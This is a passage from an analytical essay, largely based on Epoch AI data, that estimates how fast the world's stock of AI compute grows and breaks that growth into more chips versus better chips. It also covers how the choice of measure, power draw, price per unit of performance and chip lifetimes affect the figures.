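The sales data closely match the earlier estimate that Nvidia's installed chips equaled 3.9 million H100s at the end of 2024. That estimate assumes chips start running three months after they are sold, so the chips running at the end of 2024 should be those sold by the end of September. According to Epoch AI's table, Nvidia sold about 3.45 million H100-equivalents from the start of 2022 to that date. Chips sold before 2022 would all have been running by the end of March 2022, when the installed stock was about 0.43 million. Adding the two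 figures gives 3.88 million.

The same sum for earlier years agrees less well (in millions of H100-equivalents):

| End of year | Installed stock, earlier estimate | Stock before 2022 plus later sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 1.35 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 3.88 |

The earlier estimate for the end of 2022 is nearly 40% higher. It seems to include some capacity that Nvidia sold later, probably because the clusters in its dataset had too many of the new H100s at that point. This helps explain why the installed stock appeared to grow only 1.7-fold in 2023, despite a surge in sales. On the sales data, it grew about 2.2-fold in 2023 and 2.9-fold in 2024. The surge took time to affect the stock because chips take time to install and because sales were still small relative to the existing stock for much of 2023.

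The agreement at the end of 2024 is good evidence that neither method badly misjudges how much computing power Nvidia's customers got for their money, since one used clusters to determine the mix of chips and the other used company statements. But both methods start from Nvidia's data-center revenue, and the sum above takes its pre-2022 stock from the earlier estimate, so the agreement doesn't rule out errors in those shared figures.

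### Why 2.3, 2.5 and 3.3 are compatible

| Growth factor per year | Chips | Period | What grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Nvidia | 2019 to 2024 | Installed stock |
| 3.3 | Nvidia and Google, with AMD, Huawei and Amazon from 2024 | 2022 to 2025 | Quarterly sales |
| 2.5 | All major companies | 2024 to mid-2026 | Quarterly sales |

The choice of period accounts for most of the gap. The estimate of 2.3 includes several years before the surge of 2023 and only one full year after it. The estimate of 3.3 covers less than four years, so the surge has much more weight in it, while the estimate of 2.5 excludes the surge. The choice of companies matters less, since Nvidia's sales alone also grew by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

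Nvidia's cumulative total grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year from the end of 2022 to September 2025, counting the table's sales plus the 0.43 million H100-equivalents from before 2022. That is slower than its sales grew, but faster than the factor of 2.3 a year over the longer period.

In 2025, by contrast, the stock grew faster than the additions to it, because it was still catching up with the earlier surge in additions. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year while newly installed compute grew 2.7 times. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times the 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025, they will add about 33 million to a stock of about 20 million, bringing it to roughly 53 million at the end of 2026, 2.6 times its size a year earlier. If additions kept growing at that pace, the stock's annual growth factor would settle at 2.5.

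## How the choice of measure changes the growth rate

The growth rates given so far are all for peak arithmetic speed. Measuring another property of the same chips can give a very different rate. The table compares Nvidia's sales in the third quarter of 2025 with those of a year earlier, using Epoch AI's unit counts and power ratings and Nvidia's chip specifications.

| What is counted | Growth factor over the year |
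|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Rated electrical power | 1.9 |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | 2.9 |
| Peak 8-bit FLOP/s | 2.9 |
| Peak 4-bit FLOP/s | 7.2 |

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. Its growth is given as a range because Epoch counts the H100 (3.35 terabytes a second) and the H200 (4.8 terabytes a second) together. In the last row, chips without a 4-bit mode are counted at their 8-bit speed because they can process 4-bit numbers as 8-bit ones.

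### Number formats

The 16-bit and 8-bit rows are the same because all of these chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The choice between formats matters when the period begins before one of them was available. At the end of 2018, Nvidia's installed stock consisted mostly of Volta chips, whose tensor cores had no 8-bit mode. Counting at 8 bits would leave that starting stock about the same but nearly double the stock at the end of 2024. Growth over the six years would then be about 300-fold instead of 150-fold, or 2.6 times a year instead of 2.3.

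Adding a 4-bit mode to a chip, with no other changes, doubles its peak speed on paper, but the gain in practice depends on the job. Suppose a job takes 10 seconds of arithmetic at 8 bits, and 6 seconds' worth of that work can run at 4 bits without making the model's answers worse. The arithmetic now takes 3 + 4 = 7 seconds, a speedup of 1.43. If the chip also needs 9 seconds to fetch data in parallel with the arithmetic, the job goes from 10 seconds to 9, a speedup of only 1.11.

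Storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 8 also halves the data a chip has to fetch. Older chips without a 4-bit mode can get the same gain by converting the numbers after reading them.

Nvidia's B300 shows how much the number format can affect a comparison. It has 50% more 4-bit speed than the B200, but the same 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth, and its power rating is 17% higher. The B300 therefore performs 29% more 4-bit operations per watt than the B200, but 14% fewer 8-bit operations per watt.

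A new format therefore adds real growth only to the extent that developers use it and the speed of arithmetic limits their work. Earlier formats took three to four years to become widespread. The factor of 7.2 in the table includes the whole gain in the year the chips were sold, which is too early, while the 8-bit measure always excludes it. Even when fully used, a format that doubles speed provides a one-time gain.

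### Inference capacity

Capacity can also be measured by how much text the chips can generate for users, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents, which work through a task in many steps) grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, agentic capacity doubles every 5.5 months and 8-bit compute every 8.7. Agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit compute rose by 77% in the year.

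To see why FLOP/s can be a poor guide to inference, consider a model of the process in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A chip first processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must read the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, from memory. Epoch calculated the time this takes on a rack of 72 linked B200s running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. For *B* users served together, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the times in milliseconds are roughly:

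arithmetic time = 1.5*B*

memory time = 869 + 0.5*B*

Reading the 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times takes 869 milliseconds, and the users share those reads. Reading each user's context, the text the model has to take into account, takes 0.5 milliseconds. If arithmetic and reading overlap fully, the total time is the longer of the arithmetic time and the reading time.

With 100 users, arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and reading takes 919, so the arithmetic units are idle 84% of the time and doubling the FLOP/s would not speed up the work. With 2,000 users, arithmetic takes 3,000 milliseconds and reading takes 1,869, so doubling the FLOP/s would make the work 1.6 times as fast.

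Agents put a particular strain on memory. Each step adds to the context, and the chips keep a processed copy of it to avoid reprocessing it. Long conversations can fill the chips' fast memory and force operators to move these copies to slower storage, according to SemiAnalysis.

Linked chips can hold more agents because they can share one copy of a model's weights. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500, leaving 140 for contexts. By Epoch's figures, a context of 128,000 tokens takes about 4.5 gigabytes, so the server has room for 31 agents, or about 4 per chip. A rack of 72 B200s has 13,400 gigabytes and also needs only one copy of the weights, so it has room for nearly 2,900 agents, or about 40 per chip. That is about ten times as many per chip, although a B200 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 and 2.3 times the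 memory. Other limits, such as arithmetic speed, may keep the rack from serving that many agents at once. Operators can also spread a model over several H100 servers, but the links between servers are much slower.

Links and shared memory probably explain more of the gap between 4.6 and 2.6 than bandwidth alone does. Epoch AI estimated that memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 4.1 a year and compute by 3.4, but this is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's chips. The B200 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100, slightly less than its gain in 8-bit speed, and bandwidth grew more slowly than FLOP/s in the table above.

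Nvidia reports much larger gains. In a test that replays recorded coding sessions, Nvidia found that a rack of 72 B300s ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. The B300 provides only 1.26 times as many 8-bit FLOP/s per watt of rated chip power as the H200. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reported up to 30 times the B300 rack's throughput per megawatt for Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. These figures are a vendor's best cases. If a 20-fold gain were typical, the world's inference capacity would have grown by far more than a factor of 4.6 as Blackwell replaced Hopper.

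Inference capacity is a flawed measure because it depends on the job. Epoch estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Capacity also depends on software. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, raises total throughput 1.6 to 2 times on the same chips. A growth rate for inference capacity therefore means little without a specified model, prompt length and software.

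In May 2026, Epoch itself projected that inference capacity would grow 3.4 times a year, about as fast as compute. Its model did not explicitly represent the links between chips, which may be why this rate was lower than the 4.6 in the November result.

### Peak and achieved speed

Chips also fall short of their ratings. Epoch compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips, and the model fit best with the chips at 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time spent moving data between chips. These corrections cut the estimated output of the B200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

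The gap between peak and achieved speed does not affect the growth rate if chips reach a constant share of their peak speed. But if that share rose from 40% to 50% in a year while the stock's peak speed grew 2.5 times, the stock would do 3.1 times as much work.

### Electrical power

The next table adds up the rated power of the chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 sales data, starting with sales in 2022. The ratings cover only the chips, not servers or cooling.

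| Chips sold by the end of | Rated power (GW) | H100-equivalents (million) | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1,230 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 910 |
| 2024 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 790 |
| September 2025 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 660 |

The jump in 2024 is partly due to AMD, Huawei and Amazon entering the data that year. The power figures are slightly low for 2024 and 2025 because the data give no wattage for Amazon's oldest chips. In the 12 months to September 2025, cumulative power grew about 2.7 times and cumulative compute 3.3 times.

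Power grows more slowly than computing capacity because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt. Smaller transistors use less energy per operation, and newer designs use less energy to move data around the chip. A B200 draws 1.7 times as much power as an H100 but is 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so it does 47% more arithmetic per watt.

Other data show similar gains in efficiency. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data-center power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold a year, which implies that efficiency rose 33% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, which implies a gain of about 43% a year. For the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that performance grew by a factor of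 2.5 each year while power doubled, a gain of 25% a year.

Rated power differs from electricity used because chips often draw less than their rating, while cooling and other equipment add to a site's consumption. According to Epoch AI, AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, about as much as New York State. Epoch AI had published a figure of "over 10 GW" for chips alone in January, but the July figure is too rough to calculate a growth rate from the two.

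### Chips sold but not yet running

Sales data include chips that are still in a warehouse or in a building without power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a late-2025 interview that the company was short of powered buildings rather than chips, and that the shortage could leave chips in inventory. The number of chips waiting to be used is unknown because companies do not publish it.

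While a constant delay does not affect the growth rate, a lengthening one lowers it. Suppose the stock of chips sold grows by a factor *g* a year, and the delay between sale and first use lengthens by *m* months during the year. The chips running at the end of the year are then those sold only 12 − *m* months after the ones running at the start, so:

growth factor of the running stock = *g*<sup>(12 − *m*)/12</sup>

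If *g* is 2.5 and the delay rises from three months to six over a year, the running stock grows only 2.0 times that year, because the share of sold compute that is running falls from 80% to 63%. If the delay then stays at six months, growth returns to 2.5 times a year.

The largest sites show no such slowdown. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since August 2024, faster than world chip sales. But a developer that builds a record site may get power sooner than others, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Epoch's data-center database, which uses satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026. Better coverage would let researchers measure the running stock more directly.

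### Which measure to use

Peak 8-bit FLOP/s is the best default for tracking the stock over several years because manufacturers publish it for most chips and it does not depend on software. It also suits questions about training, once adjusted for the share of peak speed that real jobs achieve. Peak 4-bit FLOP/s is useful only for work that developers are known to run at 4 bits.

Inference capacity for a stated model and prompt length is a better measure of how many users or agents the industry can serve, though it is harder to estimate. Gigawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment, are the appropriate measure for questions about electricity supply. Estimates of the compute available on a particular date should also exclude chips that are not yet running, which affects the current total more than growth over several years.

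## More chips or better chips

The capacity of the chips sold in a quarter equals the number of chips times their average performance, so its growth splits into two factors:

growth factor of capacity = growth factor of the number of chips × growth factor of performance per chip

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it possible to say what share of the growth each factor supplied. From the first quarter of 2023 to the fourth, Nvidia's sales rose from 152,000 chips to 466,000, a factor of 3.07. The average chip went from 0.60 to 0.96 H100-equivalents, a factor of 1.60. Together they raised capacity 4.9-fold:

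ln 4.9 = ln 3.07 + ln 1.60, or 1.59 = 1.12 + 0.47

The increase in the number of chips therefore accounted for 70% of the growth (1.12 ÷ 1.59), and better chips accounted for the other 30%. These figures, and the other splits of chip sales below, are new calculations from Epoch AI's sales data, at 8-bit precision.

### Nvidia's sales since 2022

| Period | Number of chips | Performance per chip | Capacity |
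|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 to Q1 2023 | 0.67 | 1.91 | 1.28 |
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2023 | 3.07 | 1.60 | 4.91 |
| Q4 2023 to Q3 2024 | 2.29 | 0.81 | 1.85 |
| Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 0.97 | 2.94 | 2.85 |
| Whole period | 4.56 | 7.29 | 33.3 |
| Whole period, per year | 1.60 | 1.84 | 2.94 |

Whether growth came mainly from more chips or better chips depends heavily on the dates, and over a single well-chosen year either one can seem to explain all of it. When a new generation arrives, performance per chip jumps, while the number of chips sold stalls or falls because sales of the old model shrink before the new one reaches the same volume. Between changeovers, most of the growth comes from selling more chips. The whole period covers two changeovers, from a quarter in which Nvidia sold only A100s to one in which it sold mostly Blackwells, and over that span the two factors contributed nearly equally.

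Average performance per chip fell by 19% between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2024. Nvidia had begun selling the H20, its weakened chip for China, which made up 26% of the chips it sold that quarter but only 5% of the capacity. The average changes only when the mix of models changes, which can result from government policy as well as engineering. US export rules had almost ended H20 sales by the third quarter of 2025. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of chips sold fell by 3% and performance per chip rose 2.9-fold. If H20s are excluded from both quarters, the number of chips rose 1.28-fold and performance per chip rose 2.3-fold.

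### All the large companies

Across all five companies in the January 2026 data, sales rose from 2.25 million chips in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.70 million a year later, while the average chip's capacity rose from 0.60 to 1.44 H100-equivalents. Cheap, weak chips have a large effect on this split between more chips and better chips, because they add many units but little capacity.

| Chips included | Number of chips | Performance per chip | Share of growth from better chips |
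|---|---|---|---|
| All, January 2026 data | 1.20 | 2.39 | 83% |
| All, with lower Trainium2 counts | 1.09 | 2.54 | 91% |
| The same, without H20s and Amazon's oldest chips | 1.42 | 2.09 | 68% |

The second row reflects Epoch's cut to its Trainium2 estimate. Dividing the spending in Epoch's newer data by $4,000 a chip gives about 80,000 Trainium2s in the first of the two quarters and 290,000 in the second, instead of 125,000 and 575,000. The third row also drops Amazon's Trainium1 and Inferentia chips. The January data contain a speculative 250,000 of these in every quarter of 2024 and none in 2025, so including them understates the growth in the number of chips. Better chips account for most of the growth in all three rows, but the data can't support a figure as precise as 83% or 91%.

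### Late 2025 and 2026

Nvidia sold 2,957,362 H100-equivalents in the full fourth quarter of 2025, according to an Epoch figure reported in *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026). Epoch's spending data imply that this was about 1.19 million chips, 2% fewer than a year earlier, but performance per chip was 2.4 times as high.

But this source of growth was running out. By that quarter, about 98% of the chips Nvidia sold were Blackwells. The B200 and B300 have the same 8-bit speed, so a complete switch to Blackwell could raise the average by only about 1% more. Since Epoch AI found no Rubin revenue up to July 2026, any growth in the 8-bit capacity Nvidia sold in the first half of that year must have come almost entirely from more chips.

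In Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026, the capacity of the Google TPUs it shipped doubled. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a 65% rise in the number of chips, which accounted for 72% of the growth. Over a full year, better chips accounted for most of the growth. Google bought about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, and about 800,000 were shipped in the 2026 quarter, but the average chip had become about 2.5 times as powerful. In between, shipments dropped to around 485,000 a quarter as the TPU v7 replaced the v6e.

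### What counts as one chip

All these counts treat a package as one chip. A package is the unit a buyer installs, and it contains memory and one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. An H100 has one large die and a Blackwell has two. Nvidia's chief executive counts dies, so by his count a rack with 72 Blackwell packages holds 144 GPUs.

Counting Nvidia's dies changes the result for the year to the third quarter of 2025 completely:

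| Unit | Number | Performance per unit | Share of growth from larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 0.97 | 2.94 | –3% |
| Dies | 1.80 | 1.58 | 56% |

With the H20s again excluded, the number of dies rose 2.4-fold, while performance per die rose by only a quarter. Most of the apparent improvement in chips comes from putting two dies in one package.

Packages are the better count for a data-center operator, who has to buy, install and connect them. A package with two tightly linked dies is also more useful than two separate dies. Dies better reflect a factory's workload, since Nvidia needed far more silicon even though it sold slightly fewer packages. Dies are a poor unit for comparing companies, however, because AMD builds its MI300X from eight small compute dies. Silicon area would be fairer. Epoch AI does something similar in its work on supply, converting chip sales into the wafers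 and memory needed to make them.

### Where the gains per chip come from

The next table compares successive Nvidia flagships, using Nvidia's specifications and Epoch's power ratings.

| Growth factor | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Transistors per package | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Transistors per die | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Rated power | 1.75 | 1.7 |
| Speed per watt | 1.8 | 1.5 |

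The H100's die is slightly smaller than the A100's, so it holds more transistors only because each one is smaller. Nvidia used the extra transistors to fit 22% more processor cores and to double the number of matrix operations each core can do per clock cycle. It also raised the clock speed by 30%. Multiplying 1.22 by 2 and 1.3 gives the factor of 3.2.

Nvidia had less room to do that with Blackwell. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, makes the H100 and the B200 with closely related processes, so the transistors didn't shrink much. Nvidia also couldn't make the die much bigger, because the H100's already covers 814 square millimeters and a standard lithography machine can print at most about 858 in one exposure. Nvidia therefore joined two dies in one package. A future package could hold more, but each additional die takes more silicon and power.

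Power has contributed more than the phrase "better chips" suggests. The average chip Nvidia sold in the second quarter of 2022 had a rating of 400 watts. By the third quarter of 2025 the average was about 1,230. The 7.3-fold gain in performance per chip over that period is thus 3.1 times more power multiplied by 2.4 times more speed per watt. An operator with a fixed supply of electricity would get only the 2.4. (The chips' ratings also understate what the operator has to supply, since a whole data center typically needs about twice as much, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.)

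Coarser number formats have also brought gains. Going from 32 bits to 8 gave a factor of about four over the past decade, and going to 4 bits gives another factor of two where developers can use it, but Epoch AI sees little or no room for further gains below 4 bits.

### The leading AI supercomputers

Data on the largest machines cover a longer period and do not depend on revenue. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025.

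| Property | Growth factor per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance at 16 bits | 2.5 | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 | 1.25 to 1.43 |

More chips and better chips contributed equally here, much as they did in Nvidia's sales over two changeovers. Performance per chip grew 1.6 times a year, faster than the 1.38 times a year at which AI chips in general improved at 16 bits. According to the paper, this is because the top machines use the best chips available, not average ones. Dividing the growth in performance by the growth in cost shows that performance per dollar grew about 1.3 times a year. Cost grew about 19% a year faster than the number of chips, so the machines used steadily more expensive chips.

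The estimate that the number of chips grows by a factor of 1.6 a year is less certain than its interval implies. In January 2019 the leader by chip count was Summit, with 27,648 Nvidia V100s, and in March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Between those dates, the leading count grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year. The paper says that including machines built before 2019 would probably lower the rate. Its dataset also ends before Blackwell chips reached large sites and covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, though it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

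Computing power at the largest site can grow for a while through more chips alone. Epoch AI records that the largest single site went from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, both at Colossus, and to 300,000 in June at Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic. If New Carlisle contained only Trainium2s at that point, it needed about 445,000 of them, which means the record tripled even though performance per chip fell by a third.

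### Spending and performance per dollar

A package can be made larger, so "one chip" is a slippery unit. A dollar is steadier, and it gives a second way to split the same growth:

growth factor of capacity = growth factor of spending × growth factor of performance per dollar

In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar across all the AI chips bought each quarter had risen 49% a year since the start of 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 chip models, weights them by sales and adjusts for inflation. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while nearly everyone was buying Hoppers, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

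The 49% is somewhat high as a measure of 8-bit capacity. Epoch multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so the B300 counts as 1.5 B200s because of its extra 4-bit speed. This method also overstates the 8-bit capacity of Google's old TPU v4, which runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, but that raises the starting point and so lowers the growth rate. Counting both chips at 8 bits gives growth of about 44% a year, well inside Epoch's interval.

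The next table uses the 8-bit recount and Epoch's spending data in constant dollars.

| Years compared | Spending | Performance per dollar | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1 | 1.26 | 3.9 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6 | 1.68 | 2.7 |

The second row matches the 2.7-fold rise in newly installed compute that Epoch AI reported for 2025, which gives some support to the recount. The first row overstates the growth in spending because the data include AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024. Without them, spending grew about 2.7-fold.

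From the first quarter of 2023 to the last of 2025, quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, almost 16-fold, while performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold. Spending therefore supplied about three quarters of the growth. This seems to clash with the first split, in which better chips did most of the work in the latest year. The two fit together because the better chips also cost more:

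growth factor of performance per chip = growth factor of performance per dollar × growth factor of price per chip

Among chips with price data, performance per chip rose 2.34-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 1.85-fold and the average price rose 27%, which together account for the increase. Part of the improvement therefore came from buyers paying more for bigger chips.

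Google's latest changeover, from the TPU v6e to the v7, shows that a more powerful chip isn't always better value. At the prices in the January data, $4,300 for a v6e and $13,000 for a v7, the newer chip is 2.5 times as fast but provides about 17% less 8-bit compute per dollar. Broadcom's accounts are consistent with this. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* put the company's AI chip revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 at 3.2 times its level a year earlier, while TPU capacity shipped had risen about threefold. The comparison is loose because the revenue also includes networking equipment and chips for other customers.

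Profit margins also distort performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia B200 costs around $6,400 to make and puts its price at $37,000. Google pays its suppliers much closer to manufacturing cost for its own chips, which is a large part of why a dollar spent on a Google v6e buys almost six times as much compute as a dollar spent on an Nvidia H100. If buyers shift from Nvidia to custom chips, performance per dollar rises even if the technology doesn't improve.

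### Which kind of growth can last

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, the same rate that the supercomputer data imply. Nvidia's flagship chips have improved faster. The B300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. Without the gain from 4-bit arithmetic, the multiple is about 25, or about 42% a year. Growth of 32% to 44% a year therefore looks reasonable to expect, though the lower end seems more likely to me because there is little left to gain from smaller number formats and dies are near their maximum size.

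If spending on AI chips stopped growing, additions to the stock would grow only as fast as computing power per dollar improves, doubling about every two to two and a half years instead of every nine months. Growth in the total stock would then slow toward the same rate. To keep additions growing 2.5 times a year, buyers have to raise their spending by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 every year. Epoch AI's data put spending on AI chips at $196 billion in 2025. If it grew that fast, it would reach between $3 trillion and $5 trillion a year in 2030, not counting buildings, networks and power plants. Epoch AI also finds that the power drawn by each dollar's worth of chips has stayed roughly flat, so electricity would have to grow about as fast as spending.

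Lower margins could bring a one-time cut in the cost of compute. If competition forced Nvidia to halve the price of a B200, each dollar spent on that chip would buy twice the compute, and Nvidia would still keep about 65% of the price as gross margin. At the recent rate of growth, compute doubles every nine months, so the price cut would offset nine months of growth.

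## How quickly older chips become a small share of the stock

At any of the growth rates measured so far, AI chips more than three years old hold less than a tenth of the world's AI compute, even if none of them has ever failed. Suppose the stock is *S* today and has grown by a factor *g* each year. It was *S* ÷ *g*<sup>t</sup> *t* years ago. Every chip now older than *t* years was already in the stock then, so all those chips together cannot hold more than that amount:

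share of the stock in chips older than *t* years ≤ 1 ÷ *g*<sup>t</sup>

The formula gives an upper limit on the older chips' share because some of those chips have since failed. If growth has been uneven, the limit is the stock of *t* years ago divided by today's stock.

| Age of chips | *g* = 1.3 | *g* = 2.3 | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 year | 77% | 43% | 40% | 30% |
| Over 2 years | 59% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
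| Over 3 years | 46% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Over 5 years | 27% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Chips more than three years old can make up at most one twelfth of the stock if it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, one thirty-sixth if the factor is 3.3, and nearly half if it is 1.3. This maximum would rise gradually after a slowdown, because it depends on growth over the past three years. If the annual growth factor dropped from 2.5 to 1.3, the maximum would rise from 6% to 12% after one year, 24% after two and 46% after three.

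Sales data that start in 2022 therefore miss little of today's stock. Epoch AI chose its starting dates mainly because more information is available for recent years. It also notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, those shipments make up at least 84% of it.

### Shares of Nvidia's generations

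The next table shows each generation's share of the installed Nvidia stock. The shares come from the series in which Epoch AI infers the mix of chips from known clusters.

| End of year | Pascal | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4% | 96% | – | – |
| 2020 | 2% | 74% | 24% | – |
| 2021 | 1% | 33% | 66% | – |
| 2022 | under 1% | 12% | 87% | – |
| 2023 | under 1% | 6% | 62% | 33% |
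| 2024 | under 1% | 2% | 21% | 77% |

A generation's share falls as fast as the rule predicts only after customers stop buying it. The stock grew about sixfold between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, so the chips in place at the start could make up at most 16% of it two years later. Volta still held 33%, because customers kept installing Voltas during 2020 and roughly doubled the generation's capacity. They stopped buying Voltas in early 2021, when the generation held about 62% of the stock. Three years later the stock was 10.4 times as large, so Volta could make up at most 6% of it, and its actual share was 4%.

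Hopper's share has fallen faster. It was 75% of Nvidia's cumulative capacity at the end of 2024, based on Epoch AI's sales data plus the 0.43 million H100-equivalents installed before that data begins. This is close to the 77% in the table, which comes from a different method. Hopper's share fell to 52% by the middle of 2025 and about 33% by the end of the year, when Blackwell's was 62%. The year-end figures include Nvidia's full fourth-quarter sales.

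Nvidia's sales shifted abruptly to Blackwell. According to Epoch AI's methodology, Blackwell brought in about a third of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and nearly 70% of its data-center compute revenue in the next. Volta and Ampere each fell below half of the Nvidia stock around four years after their introduction. Hopper did so in less than three years, at least by sales, which run a few months ahead of installation.

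Nvidia still sells some Hopper chips. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) forecast that Blackwell would make up 71% of the company's high-end GPU shipments in 2026, up from 61%, with Hopper and Rubin making up most of the rest. If Nvidia's cumulative capacity grows by a factor of 2.3 to 2.5 during 2026, the Hoppers sold by the end of 2025 will account for 13% to 14% of it at the end of 2026. Selling another million H200s would raise Hopper's share by about three percentage points.

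Older chips make up a larger share of the stock when it is measured by number of chips or electrical power than when it is measured by computing capacity in FLOP/s. By October 2025, Ampere chips made up 11% of the AI chips Nvidia had sold since 2022 and 5.5% of their rated power, but only 3% of their computing capacity.

### Dilution and retirement

A chip generation's share of the stock can fall because owners retire its chips, or because newer chips enlarge the total (dilution). Ampere's share fell from 87% at the end of 2022 to 21% at the end of 2024. This was entirely due to dilution, since Ampere's capacity grew by about 11% over the same period.

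For Volta, both played a part. Its capacity peaked at 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s in early 2021, and Epoch AI still counted 8.1 × 10<sup>19</sup>, about three quarters of the peak, at the end of 2024. In between, its share fell by a factor of 30, which splits into two factors:

fall in share = growth of the total stock × shrinkage of Volta's own capacity = 22 × 1.36

Measured in logarithms, dilution by newer chips accounts for 91% of the fall in Volta's share. If every Volta chip had survived, the generation would have held 2.8% of the stock at the end of 2024 instead of 2.1%.

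The estimate for retirement is probably too low. Epoch's method assumes that chips last five years on average, but its figures for Pascal stay at exactly 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s from late 2018 to the end of 2024, by which time about nine in ten of those chips should have failed. The breakdown by generation therefore seems to leave out most of the assumed failures. Volta's decline may instead reflect known clusters that were replaced, which Epoch removes separately. If Voltas had lasted five years on average from the dates customers installed them, about half of their peak capacity would remain, or 1.4% of the 2024 stock. Even then, dilution would account for about four fifths of the fall in Volta's share.

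### How long the chips last

Epoch's five years is a compromise between two studies with very different results. Ostrouchov and colleagues followed the 18,688 Nvidia GPUs of Titan, a US government supercomputer, for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. The other figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, during which Grattafiori and colleagues recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days:

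16,384 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 268 failures ≈ 3,300 days, or about 9 years per GPU

Five years is roughly the geometric mean of the two figures. Both are lower bounds on a chip's life because, as Epoch AI points out, a GPU that fails once often works again after a restart.

Counts of replaced chips suggest much longer lives. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites the Delta cluster at the US supercomputing center NCSA, where operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days. That is 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, though two replacements are too few to give a precise H100 rate. Neither rate can be projected over decades, because two and a half years of observation is too short to show when chips begin to wear out. Older machines give better evidence about wear. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 27,756 V100s ran at over 80% utilization for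 five and a half years, and only 0.4% ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct.

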